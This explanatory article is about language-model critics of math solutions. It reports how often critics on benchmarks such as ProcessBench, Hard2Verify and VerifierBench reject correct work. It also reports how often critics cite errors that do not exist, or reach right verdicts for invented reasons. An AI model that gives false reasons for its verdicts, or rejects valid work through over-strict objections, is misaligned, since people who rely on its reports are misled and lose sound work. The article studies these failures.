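# Fabricated step errors in language-model critiques of correct math solutions

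## What a step-level critic does and what counts as a fabricated error

A step-level critic is a language model that reads a math problem and a worked solution, writes a step-by-step critique of the solution, and then gives a verdict on whether the solution is correct. Many papers call the same kind of model a verifier. A critic can err by passing a flawed solution or by rejecting a sound one. When it rejects a sound solution, it usually gives a reason, and sometimes that reason is a fabricated error, which is a claimed mistake that the solution does not contain. For example, the critic may miscalculate and blame the solution, claim that a step says something it does not, or call a valid piece of algebra invalid.

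### The task

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set out the task in a form that later papers adopted. The benchmark holds 3,400 solutions that open-weight language models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Each solution is divided into steps numbered from zero. Because models break their text into paragraphs erratically, Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the breaks so that each step was a reasonably complete move in the argument. The critic goes through the steps and ends its critique with a boxed number, which is the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if it finds none. A program compares that number with the one human experts chose, and the benchmark does not score the rest of the critique.

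The task stops at the earliest error because later steps are hard to judge. If a step gives x = 2 instead of x = 3, the algebra in the later steps may be valid but use the wrong value.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the critic's output as a sequence (c₁, j₁, …, c_k, j_k, a), where c_i is the prose critique of step i, j_i is the judgement of that step (1 for correct, −1 for incorrect), and a is the final answer. The critic stops at the first step k that it judges incorrect and sets a = k. If it judges every step correct, it sets a = −1. Raw outputs are therefore easy to misread, because −1 means an incorrect step when it is the value of j_i but a solution with no incorrect steps when it is the value of a.

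Human graders, training pipelines and systems that revise their own proofs all depend on these outputs. Models can produce candidate proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use a critic to discard bad candidates first. A valid proof that the critic discards never reaches a mathematician. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof-writing model on the scores that a critic gave its proofs, and they also showed critiques to human annotators to point them at possible problems. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a critic writes a "bug report" on each draft proof for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, and the model then uses the report to try to repair the draft. For this last use, the text matters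 at least as much as the verdict because the model acts on the text.

Training and testing a critic both require solutions already labeled as correct or incorrect. Step annotations come from people who read the solution and mark where it first goes wrong. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, and a solution entered the benchmark only if three of them, out of at most five, gave the same answer. Outcome-verified labels are cheaper because a program checks a result, typically the final answer, and nobody reads the reasoning. Checking final answers can also yield labels for single steps. Yang and colleagues cut a wrong solution off after a given step, had another model finish it many times, and counted how often the finished versions reached the right answer. They labeled a step as the first error if every continuation from that step and from each later step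 failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded.

Reinforcement learning then uses such labels to improve the critic. The model writes several critiques of one solution, a program gives each a number called the reward, and training makes critiques like the higher-reward ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, training does not directly reward or penalize the stated reasons.

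### Four ways to reject a correct quadratic

Take the problem of solving x² − 6x + 5 = 0, with this solution:

1. x² − 6x + 5 = 0
2. (x − 3)² = 4
3. x = 5 or x = 1

The solution is correct, so the right verdict is that there is no error. Adding 4 to both sides of step 1 gives x² − 6x + 9 = 4, and the left side is (x − 3)². A number whose square is 4 is either 2 or −2, so x is 5 or 1. The four critiques below reject the solution anyway.

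A critic writes, "Step 2 is wrong. After completing the square, the right side should be 14." This is a fabricated error, because the critic added 9 and 5 when it should have subtracted. A reader can confirm this without redoing the algebra, because x = 5 satisfies the original equation and (5 − 3)² is 4, not 14.

The critique "Step 2 says that (x − 3)² = −4, which no real number satisfies" misquotes step 2, which has 4 on the right, not −4. A reader can see the error immediately by comparing the critique with the solution, but can't detect it from the critique alone, because no real square is negative and the reasoning from the false premise is therefore valid.

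*"Step 2 is not a valid transformation. The term −6x has disappeared, so the two equations are not equivalent."* The critic quotes the step accurately this time and offers no alternative value, but it wrongly labels a valid step invalid. The reader has to check the step by expanding (x − 3)² − 4, which gives x² − 6x + 5. That takes one line for a quadratic, but checking a step in a research proof could require a theorem the reader does not know, so this type of objection is probably the hardest to dismiss.

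*"Step 3 does not explain the ±. The solution never shows that x − 3 = ±2, so the conclusion is unjustified."* The solution does skip that line, but this is not a reason to reject the solution, because any reader can supply the line and both roots are present. This objection is over-strict, unlike the other three critiques, which make false claims.

The four can be told apart by comparing the critique's wording with the step, then checking the mathematics of the complaint, and finally asking whether the fault would invalidate the solution. Nie and colleagues automated much of this. One model proposes errors, and another classifies each one as not real, minor or substantial. Their "not real" class, which they also call hallucinated errors, combines misquotations and bad mathematics.

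*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) separates those two. Its pipeline rewrites a proof into components, and models flag errors in the components. A final checker can dismiss a flag only by quoting a passage from the original proof that correctly supplies what was flagged as missing or misstated. It may not dispute the mathematics of the flag. Such a checker could dismiss the "−4" critique if the rewriting had introduced the minus sign, but it would have to keep the "14" critique.

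Real critiques are less clear-cut than these four. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints two wrong rejections by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One solution computes the area of a rectangle 4 yards long and 5 yards wide. The critic objects that the diagram doesn't make clear which dimension belongs to which side, although the area is 20 square yards either way. The other solution squares 2.8284 and writes 8. The critic concedes that the result is right but faults the precision. Strictly speaking, the square is about 7.9998, but whether that justifies a rejection depends on the grader.

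### Hard cases

A solution can have the right final answer and still be incorrect. Suppose someone solves the same quadratic like this: x(x − 6) = −5, so x = 5 or x − 6 = −5, so x = 5 or x = 1. Both roots are right, but the argument is invalid because a product of −5 does not force either factor to take a particular value. The same method applied to x² − 6x + 8 = 0 gives 8 and −2, when the roots are 2 and 4. A critic that rejects this solution for the middle inference has found a real error, but labeling solutions by their final answers would count that rejection as a mistake.

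In *ProcessBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, experts looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers. They found one in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, so the percentages may not apply to current models. They do show that "correct solution" has to mean one whose steps are all correct, since otherwise a count of wrong rejections would include valid objections.

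Missing justifications are harder to classify because graders reasonably disagree about them. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error when it affects the validity of the solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, list the "jump in reasoning" as a separate flaw, but let annotators overlook minor errors that leave the final answer intact. Shao and colleagues' rubric gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or severe omissions. Under that rubric, a critic could defend giving the quadratic solution 0.5 for the unexplained ±, but not 0.

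Other schemes make a similar distinction under different names. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) separates a critical error, which breaks the logical chain, from a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, distinguish fatal from recoverable errors. Nie and colleagues say that the distinction depends on the task, and that an error that could cause an accident in production may be acceptable in a proof sketch.

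The number of over-strict objections depends on the grading standard, so two competent readers with different standards will report different numbers. The number of fabricated errors depends on it far less, since no rubric makes the right side equal 14. Phrasing can still determine which kind of objection a critique makes. Under every standard, "The solution does not write out x − 3 = ±2" is true and "The solution forgets the negative root of 4" is false, because x = 1 comes from that root. A reader who paraphrases the second complaint charitably will count a fabricated error as an over-strict objection.

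One remedy is to require the critic to give a flaw witness, which is checkable evidence of the claimed error, such as a counterexample or the exact false statement. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) does not count imprecise wording or naming as a witness unless it changes the mathematical claim, breaks the local inference or materially threatens the proof.

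The benchmark label can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their error locations may be inaccurate, particularly for olympiad problems. Their annotators had reference solutions but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators were unanimous for 80.1% of the solutions finally labeled "correct" but only 47.8% of those finally labeled as having an error. If a critic finds a real error that the expert annotators missed, the benchmark counts the rejection as wrong even though the critic fabricated nothing.

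The showcase critique in *DeepCritic* illustrates how hard it can be to decide what counts as a fabricated error. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is a sum of four consecutive positive even integers x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6. Step 2 of the solution sets 4x + 12 = y² and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues mark this conclusion as wrong, and their trained critic also rejects the step, on the grounds that y only needs to be even and the claim about divisibility by 4 is too strong.

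But the claim is true. Since x is even, x + 3 is odd, and y² = 4(x + 3) makes y twice an odd number, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36 and y = 6. The step is poorly argued because it never uses the fact that x is even, and a strict annotator could fairly reject it for that. The critic rejects it for a different, false reason, but a benchmark that checks only the step number would still give the critique full credit.

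Labels that record only the first error can also draw attention to a trivial mistake. Kong and colleagues point out that model-written proofs often contain a small slip well before the flaw that ruins the argument. Their annotators go through the whole proof and list the recoverable errors and the first fatal one.

A critique can also reach the right verdict while misdescribing the solution. Suppose the critic writes, "Step 2 factors the quadratic as (x − 5)(x − 1), which is correct," and accepts the solution. The factorization is right, but step 2 completes the square instead. This is not a fabricated error because the critic claims no mistake, though the same kind of misreading produces misquotations. *ScalePRM* (2025) puts such cases in a separate category, "wrong reasoning", for correct labels with incorrect or incomplete explanations.

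The same thing happens when critics reject flawed solutions, and it is more serious there. Shao and colleagues observe that a critic trained on scores alone can score a flawed proof correctly while "hallucinating non-existent issues". Kong and colleagues measured a broader version of this gap across eleven models. When they required critics to match the experts' analysis as well as the verdict, the average success rate on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points. That drop includes incomplete reasons as well as invented ones, so it doesn't show how often critics fabricate errors. Fabrication is easier to study on correct solutions, because any claim of an invalidating error is false and nobody has to work out which of several real flaws the critic meant.

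### Reasons and intent

When a critic rejects a correct solution by citing a nonexistent error, the text of the critique shows that a false claim was given as the reason for the verdict. It cannot show that the critic knew the solution was sound, wanted to reject it and made up an excuse. The natural description, that the critic invents an error to justify a rejection, implies all of this if taken literally.

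The sentence "the right side should be 14" could have come about in at least two ways. The critic may have made an arithmetic mistake and rejected the step because of it. Or it may already have been biased toward rejecting the step, and the bad arithmetic followed from that bias. The output doesn't show which happened, because the wording is the same and the critique precedes the verdict in both cases.

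Zhou and colleagues favour the second history for the failures they examined. They write that the critic's text "mainly serves to justify a pre-existing verdict", and they support this with experiments on the model's internal states. Even if they are right, leaning towards a verdict before writing the critique is very different from intending to deceive. "Fabricated" is best read like "hallucinated", as meaning that the claimed mistake corresponds to nothing in the solution, regardless of how the claim arose.

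### Counting verdicts

A critic makes a false rejection when it judges a correct solution incorrect, and a false acceptance when it judges a flawed solution correct. The acceptance rate on correct solutions is the share of them that the critic accepts, and the false-rejection rate is 100% minus this rate. A critic that accepts 180 of 200 correct solutions has an acceptance rate of 90% and a false-rejection rate of 10%.

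Zhou and colleagues and Kong and colleagues report the acceptance rate as the true positive rate (TPR), with valid solutions as the positive class. Zheng and colleagues report the same quantity as accuracy on correct samples. They combine it with accuracy on flawed samples, where the critic has to identify the step containing the error, into F1 = 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the two accuracies. A critic that accepts everything scores zero. But F1 doesn't distinguish between mistakes on correct solutions and mistakes on flawed ones. A critic with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 60% on flawed ones has an F1 of 72, and so does a critic with those figures reversed. The first wrongly rejects one in ten correct solutions, while the second rejects four in ten.

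The phrase "false positive" is worse because its meaning depends on whether an author is looking for valid solutions or errors. Two of the papers below use it in opposite senses, and a third uses it for a property of the solution that doesn't involve a critic.

| Source | Term | What the term refers to | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | false positive | a critic passes an incorrect proof | false acceptance |
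| *ScalePRM* | false positive | a critic marks a correct step as incorrect | false rejection, of one step |
| Wang and colleagues | false positive | a solution reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning | none; this describes a solution |
| Nie and colleagues, Kong and colleagues | false negative | a critic rejects a valid solution | false rejection |

None of these rates measures how often critics fabricate errors. A false rejection may be based on an over-strict objection rather than a fabricated error, and a critic may also invent a minor error, call it harmless and accept the solution. To find out how many false rejections are based on fabricated errors, someone has to read the critiques.

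## How often critics reject fully correct solutions on annotated benchmarks

Counting false rejections takes far less work than reading critiques if experts have already checked a set of solutions and marked the fully correct ones. ProcessBench and two newer benchmarks, Hard2Verify and VerifierBench, provide such sets. On these benchmarks, recent critics reject from almost none to almost half of the correct solutions, depending on the model, the difficulty of the math and the required answer format.

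### Where the correct solutions come from

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families to problems from four public test sets. Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but experts found faulty steps in many of those with right answers, so only 1,179 solutions (35%) are correct throughout. The benchmark excludes the rare cases, under 1%, in which the experts accepted every step but the final answer disagreed with the reference.

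*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder problems and solutions written by stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote stepwise solutions to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. After filtering, 200 solutions remained. By the paper's count, 78.5% of these are open-ended, against 10.3% in ProcessBench, so a critic can rarely check a solution by working out the final answer and comparing. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution took about 90 minutes to grade and then went through three rounds of review.

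The annotators labeled all 1,860 steps and marked a step as incorrect if it built on an earlier mistake, even when its own algebra was sound. By this standard, only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct. The acceptance rates Pandit and colleagues report for whole solutions are multiples of 1/42 for every critic that writes a critique, which implies that the benchmark has 42 fully correct solutions and 158 flawed ones. Changing the verdict on one correct solution therefore moves the false-rejection rate by 2.4 percentage points.

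On Hard2Verify, a critic can either mark each step right or wrong, in which case a single "wrong" counts as rejecting the solution, or name the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

VerifierBench is the half of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. Kong and colleagues collected proof problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest, and had several leading models attempt them. They then had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof repeatedly, dropped the proofs that were trivial to judge, and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training annotated the 888 proofs in the final set, and the published error counts suggest that roughly half are valid. Selecting proofs with varied verdicts probably makes false rejections more common than in an ordinary batch of proofs.

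On VerifierBench, the critic writes an assessment, lists the errors and gives the number of the first faulty step. It is prompted to judge a plausible but under-justified step "conservatively". A proof counts as fully correct only if the experts recorded no errors, fatal or recoverable, so a critic that rejects such a proof is objecting to something the experts did not think worth noting.

### Why harder problems bring more false rejections

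Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench with the benchmark's original prompt. The model accepted 96.4% of the correct solutions on GSM8K, 83.0% on MATH, 76.1% on OlympiadBench and 73.4% on Omni-MATH. Overall, it rejected 221 of the 1,179 correct solutions, or about 19%. The table compares its false-rejection rates with those of two OpenAI models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini. The experts column, derived from Zheng and colleagues' agreement statistics, gives the share of individual expert annotations on these solutions that named an error but were outvoted.

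| ProcessBench subset | Correct solutions | Mean steps | Experts | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 of 400 | 5.1 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| MATH | 406 of 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 339 of 1,000 | 8.7 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 41.6% | 23.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 241 of 1,000 | 7.4 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 34.4% | 26.6% |

One reason for the rise is length, since a longer solution gives the critic more steps to object to. If the critic has the same independent chance p of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it accepts a correct solution of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Qwen3-8B's rates and the mean solution lengths then give p ≈ 0.7% on GSM8K, 3.1% on MATH, 3.1% on OlympiadBench and 4.1% on Omni-MATH. This calculation is crude because steps are not independent and solutions vary in length. Still, it suggests that length could account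 for the whole rise from MATH to OlympiadBench, where solutions are almost three steps longer on average, but for very little of the rise from GSM8K to MATH, where they are one step longer.

The rest of the rise must come from the steps themselves. A step in an olympiad solution is harder to check than a sum in a grade-school problem, and a critic that cannot follow it may redo it wrongly or judge it unjustified. The experts show the same trend on a smaller scale, even though they had reference solutions. The comparison favors the experts, because their own votes define the labels. Even so, o1-mini stays close to them on every subset, so harder mathematics does not always produce the steep rise seen in GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B.

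A critic that rarely rejects correct solutions can still fail to locate most errors. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rejected none of the correct GSM8K solutions and at most 12% on the other subsets, but it located the error in fewer than 16% of the flawed solutions. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, rejected at least 93% of the correct solutions on every subset.

### Contest and exam proofs

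The next table covers Hard2Verify, with the critic judging every step, and VerifierBench. It leaves out ProcessBench because that benchmark's score for flawed solutions counts naming the wrong step the same as finding no error, so it doesn't show how often critics accept flawed solutions. F1 combines the two accuracies as before. The VerifierBench results are for models available in July 2026.

| Benchmark | Critic | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions accepted | F1 |
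|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 89.5 |
| Hard2Verify | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 9.5% | 85.5 |
| Hard2Verify | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 41.1% | 73.4 |
| Hard2Verify | Llama-3.3-70B | 2.4% | 83.5% | 28.2 |
| VerifierBench | GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1% | 26.7% | 76.0 |
| VerifierBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 74.1 |
| VerifierBench | Kimi-K2.6 | 19.2% | 36.9% | 70.9 |
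| VerifierBench | GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 65.9 |
| VerifierBench | Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 |
| VerifierBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 54.4 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) accepts 78.9% of the valid proofs on VerifierBench, compared with 66.9% for GPT-5.2 and 96.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. All eleven critics that Kong and colleagues tested have a higher false-acceptance rate than false-rejection rate, as do 20 of the 23 critics on Hard2Verify that write critiques. Pandit and colleagues conclude that weak critics fail mainly because they mark nearly every step as correct.

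The scoring partly explains why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are two of the three exceptions on Hard2Verify. An objection to any step, even a correct one, counts as rejecting the whole solution, so a critic that objects often will score well on flawed solutions and badly on correct ones. When GPT-5 had to identify the first wrong step instead, it succeeded on only 62.7% of the flawed solutions.

The false-rejection rate also depends on the form of answer requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejects 19% of the correct Hard2Verify solutions when it judges every step and 48% when it only has to name the first wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate rises from 10% to 48%, while for GPT-5-Mini it falls from 19% to 14%. The prompt's wording matters too. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode rejects 31% of the correct solutions with the prompt that Pandit and colleagues wrote for naming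 the first error, but only 6% with the plainer ProcessBench prompt in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Because the rate depends on both the model and the prompt, small differences between models tested with different prompts mean little.

Acceptance rates may also depend on who wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini may be biased towards its own style of argument, or GPT-5's proofs may be harder to follow. GPT-5's acceptance rate varies less with the author.

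### Strong provers that reject valid proofs

Kong and colleagues also compared how well eleven models write proofs with how well they judge them, using 31 doctoral-exam problems and 91 proofs of those problems. Models that wrote better proofs caught more of the invalid proofs they judged (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (a correlation of −0.49), but with only eleven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

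GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover of the eleven, accepts only 53.3% of the valid proofs in this subset. Most of the published rates are consistent with 46 valid proofs judged four times each, so the 53.3% is imprecise, but the gap from 78.9% is hard to attribute to the small sample. On the invalid proofs it has the best score of the eleven, 63.7%, which requires sound reasons as well as the right verdict. Its false rejections are therefore the larger problem on doctoral-exam proofs.

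Difficulty alone does not explain this, because the acceptance rates of most other critics hardly change. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 96.5% of the valid proofs in the subset and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview accepts 99.5%. The rates fall mainly for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (from 78.1% to 68.5%) and GPT-5.2 (from 66.9% to 60.9%). These three also have some of the lowest acceptance rates on the full benchmark.

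This looks different from what happens to Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench. A small model may reject olympiad solutions because it cannot follow them, which would lead it to make arithmetic mistakes and object to valid algebra. GPT-5.5-xhigh can write many of these advanced proofs itself, so it is more likely holding them to a standard that the experts did not apply. The reasons that Kong and colleagues found in its rejections support this explanation. The two models could therefore fabricate very different numbers of errors even if their false-rejection rates were identical.

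### How a single F1 score hides the difference

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview have nearly the same F1 on VerifierBench, 65.9 and 64.4, but GPT-5.2 rejects a third of the valid proofs and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview about one in seventeen. GPT-5.2 accepts fewer of the invalid proofs, 35% compared with 51%. Someone choosing on F1 alone would pick GPT-5.2, although it rejects more than five times as many valid proofs.

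Whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview makes fewer mistakes depends on how many of the proofs they receive are valid. If the VerifierBench rates carry over to a batch of 1,000 proofs, 900 of them valid, GPT-5.2 would reject about 298 valid proofs and accept 35 invalid ones, for 333 wrong verdicts. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview would reject 54 and accept 51, for 105. If only 100 of the 1,000 were valid, GPT-5.2 would make 348 mistakes and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview would make 465. F1 gives accuracy on valid proofs and accuracy on invalid proofs the same weight, whatever the mix.

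Most critics have a higher rate of false acceptances than of false rejections, but the mix of valid and invalid proofs also affects which error is more common. As models get better at proofs, more of what a critic reads will be valid, so false rejections will make up a growing share of its mistakes even if neither rate changes.

### What a false-rejection rate can show about fabrication

If a solution is correctly labeled as valid and a critic rejects it and names an error, at least one of the critic's objections is unfounded. The false-rejection rate is therefore an upper limit on how often a critic rejects a correct solution because of a fabricated error. On VerifierBench, that limit is 3.6% of valid proofs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.1% for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

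The rate of fabricated errors could be anywhere below the rejection rate, because critics also reject correct solutions for over-strict reasons. A higher rejection rate on a harder subset does not show that critics fabricate more errors there, since they could instead be demanding more justification.

Some recorded rejections may contain no objection. Zheng and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as accepting only 20% of the correct GSM8K solutions when they took a single critique of each, but all of them when they took the majority verdict of eight critiques. Missing or unreadable verdicts, which count as wrong on both correct and flawed solutions, explain the 20% better than extreme harshness does. A critic that rejected four out of five solutions would identify the right step in some of the flawed ones, and this model never did.

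The ceiling also applies only to correct solutions, and a critic can invent errors in flawed ones and still get the verdict right. Results from Hard2Verify suggest how often this could happen. When GPT-5 judges every step, it rejects 148 of the 158 flawed solutions. Pandit and colleagues' results for locating errors imply that its first "no" falls on the first real error in only 107 of them. In the other 41, GPT-5 either objected to a sound step before reaching the real error, or missed the real error and objected to something later. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the corresponding number is 62. An objection that comes too early is as unfounded as one that rejects a correct solution, but it counts as a success when only the verdict on the whole solution is scored. GPT-5 wrongly rejected only six of the correct solutions, so early objections could outnumber false rejections even if they made up a minority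 of the 41.

### When the label is wrong

All of this assumes that solutions labeled correct are correct. The first three experts disagreed on a fifth of the Omni-MATH solutions that ended up labeled correct, compared with 4.1% on GSM8K. If some of the dissenters were right, then part of the rise in "false" rejections on harder problems comes from critics finding errors that the majority of experts missed.

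Mislabeled solutions are unlikely to explain a large part of Qwen3-8B's 26.6% rejection rate on Omni-MATH solutions labeled correct. The stronger o1-mini rejects 8.3% of the same solutions. Even if all of those rejections were justified, they would account for less than a third of Qwen3-8B's rate. This estimate is not a strict limit, because o1-mini also misses real errors and could have accepted some mislabeled solutions.

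Discarding solutions has the opposite effect. The solutions that Zheng and colleagues dropped for lack of agreement must include many of the borderline cases, such as arguments that some experts found complete and others too thin. Critics would probably reject these more often than the clear-cut solutions that remain, so the published rates may be lower than the rates on unfiltered work.

On Hard2Verify, eight critics each reject exactly one of the 42 correct solutions when they judge every step. One of them is Llama-3.3-70B, which rarely objects to anything and accepts 83.5% of the flawed solutions. If all eight reject the same solution, it may be mislabeled, and its label is worth rechecking. The published rates do not show whether they do, but a list of verdicts for each solution would.

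The VerifierBench annotators saw each proof alongside model-written assessments and guesses at the first error, with instructions not to trust them. If these swayed the annotators anyway, the labels will tend to repeat models' mistakes, and critics that make the same mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

A small slip can also separate a flawed proof from a correct one. One VerifierBench proof defines a normal vector that points to the right of a curve but then applies the curvature formula for one that points to the left. The experts recorded this as a recoverable error. If they had missed the same slip in an otherwise sound proof, they would have labeled that proof fully correct, and a critic's rejection of it for the mismatch would have counted as a false rejection even though the criticism was true.

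## What the rejections say when someone reads them

A few studies in which people or models read the critiques, as well as scoring the verdicts, point to two different faults. On advanced proofs, a strong critic mostly rejected valid work because it required more detail than the experts did. On programming problems, critics rejected working code after tracing it wrongly. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models, the tasks and the methods of reading all differ.

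### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Kong and colleagues score each critique on VerifierBench twice. The first score depends only on the verdict. For the second, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acts as a meta-verifier, which evaluates the critique rather than the proof. It compares the critique with the experts' comments and step labels. An objection matches only if it concerns a step the experts marked as faulty, gives materially the same reason, and has a basis in the text of the proof.

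On invalid proofs, the average drop was 12.3 points, from 57.5% to 45.2%. The meta-verifier's assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. This is plausible because the annotations already contain the mathematics, so the meta-verifier only has to compare two texts. Kong and colleagues do not report how many critiques the experts checked.

Right verdicts come with wrong or incomplete reasons more often than the drop suggests. A full match scores 1. A rejection that finds the fatal error but misses a lesser one, or adds a few unfounded objections, scores 0.75. A rejection that misses the fatal error scores 0.5, even if its reason is entirely invented, and only a wrong verdict scores 0. If the published accuracies are averages of these scores, as the paper's appendix indicates, then at least 24.6% of the invalid proofs were correctly rejected with faulty or incomplete reasons,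 which is about 43% of all correct rejections.

The table gives both accuracies on invalid proofs for seven of the critics.

| Critic | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 14.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1% | 50.3% | 12.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 |
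| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 |

Critics that reject more proofs give more reasons that could be wrong, which explains part of the pattern. Most of the seven critics lose about a fifth of their verdict-only score, but GPT-5.5-xhigh loses a quarter and Claude Opus 4.8 only a thirteenth.

Claude's small loss may be partly an artifact of how the meta-verifier infers verdicts. Valid proofs have no expert-marked errors to match, so the two scores should agree on them, and for the other ten critics they differ by at most 0.2 points. Claude's acceptance rate, however, falls from 96.4% to 93.8%. The meta-verifier infers the verdict mainly from the critique's list of errors and ignores the step number, so Claude probably listed an issue in some valid proofs while reporting that no step was wrong. If it did the same on invalid proofs, the second score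 would include rejections that the first had missed, making Claude's loss look smaller.

A critique can lose points without fabricating an error. It may overlook a notation slip, or it may correctly object to a step that the experts failed to mark, which loses points because the meta-verifier treats the experts' annotations as final.

In an older study, *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators rated the quality of critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that scores a critique by its verdict. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques had a correct verdict and were still rated low quality. About a third of the critiques with correct verdicts were therefore poor.

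The evaluators rated 78% of the critiques with wrong verdicts as high quality, compared with 68% of those with right verdicts, which complicates this result. That would be odd if "quality" meant sound reasons for the verdict. Tang and colleagues hold that a good critique is one that leads to a better solution, so the evaluators may have been rating usefulness. The ratings support the claim that a right verdict does not guarantee a good critique, but they don't measure how many false statements the critiques contain.

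For their own benchmark, Tang and colleagues dropped the rating and had each model correct the solution it had criticized. A program then checked the new answer. Most of the 2024 models they tested changed some right answers to wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points on two sets of specialist science questions. Such a change suggests that the model acted on a mistake that was not there. But the model could also have written a sound critique and then botched the correction, and checking only the answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

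In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had programmers read arguments that an early version of GPT-4 wrote about code. The dataset has 648 programming problems, about half with working solutions and half with solutions into which GPT-4 had inserted a bug. Two programmers independently judged each solution, supplied test cases, and then read one argument that the code worked and one that it didn't. According to a language model that sorted their comments, the programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict.

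That proportion is probably higher than it would be for ordinary critiques. Recchia and colleagues chose the buggy solutions because GPT-4 had missed the bugs. To get an argument against each solution, they told the model that the code had a bug and asked what it was. A model that has already missed a bug is likely to name the wrong one when told to name one. The result does show how a critique can give the right verdict and an invented reason, because here the prompt supplied the verdict.

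### Why GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs

Kong and colleagues also sorted two critics' false rejections on VerifierBench by type of objection. They classed 94 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 95 false rejections as over-strict and one as "other". Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model used to select the proofs, made 17 false rejections, of which they classed 12 as over-strict and five as mismatches of interpretation.

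In their scheme, a rejection is over-strict if the critic faults a valid proof for skipping a conventional step, using an equivalent boundary convention, or having a harmless flaw in presentation. In their example, a stability argument uses a standard linear approximation, and the critic rejects it for omitting the routine derivation. A rejection is a mismatch of interpretation if the critic settles on one reading of an object or convention and rejects an equivalent one.

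Kong and colleagues do not say whether a person or a model sorted the objections, and they report no second reader. The experts' labels establish that the 95 proofs were valid, but not which category each objection belongs in. The sorting is therefore much less well supported than the meta-verifier's comparisons, and the 96.7% agreement does not apply to it.

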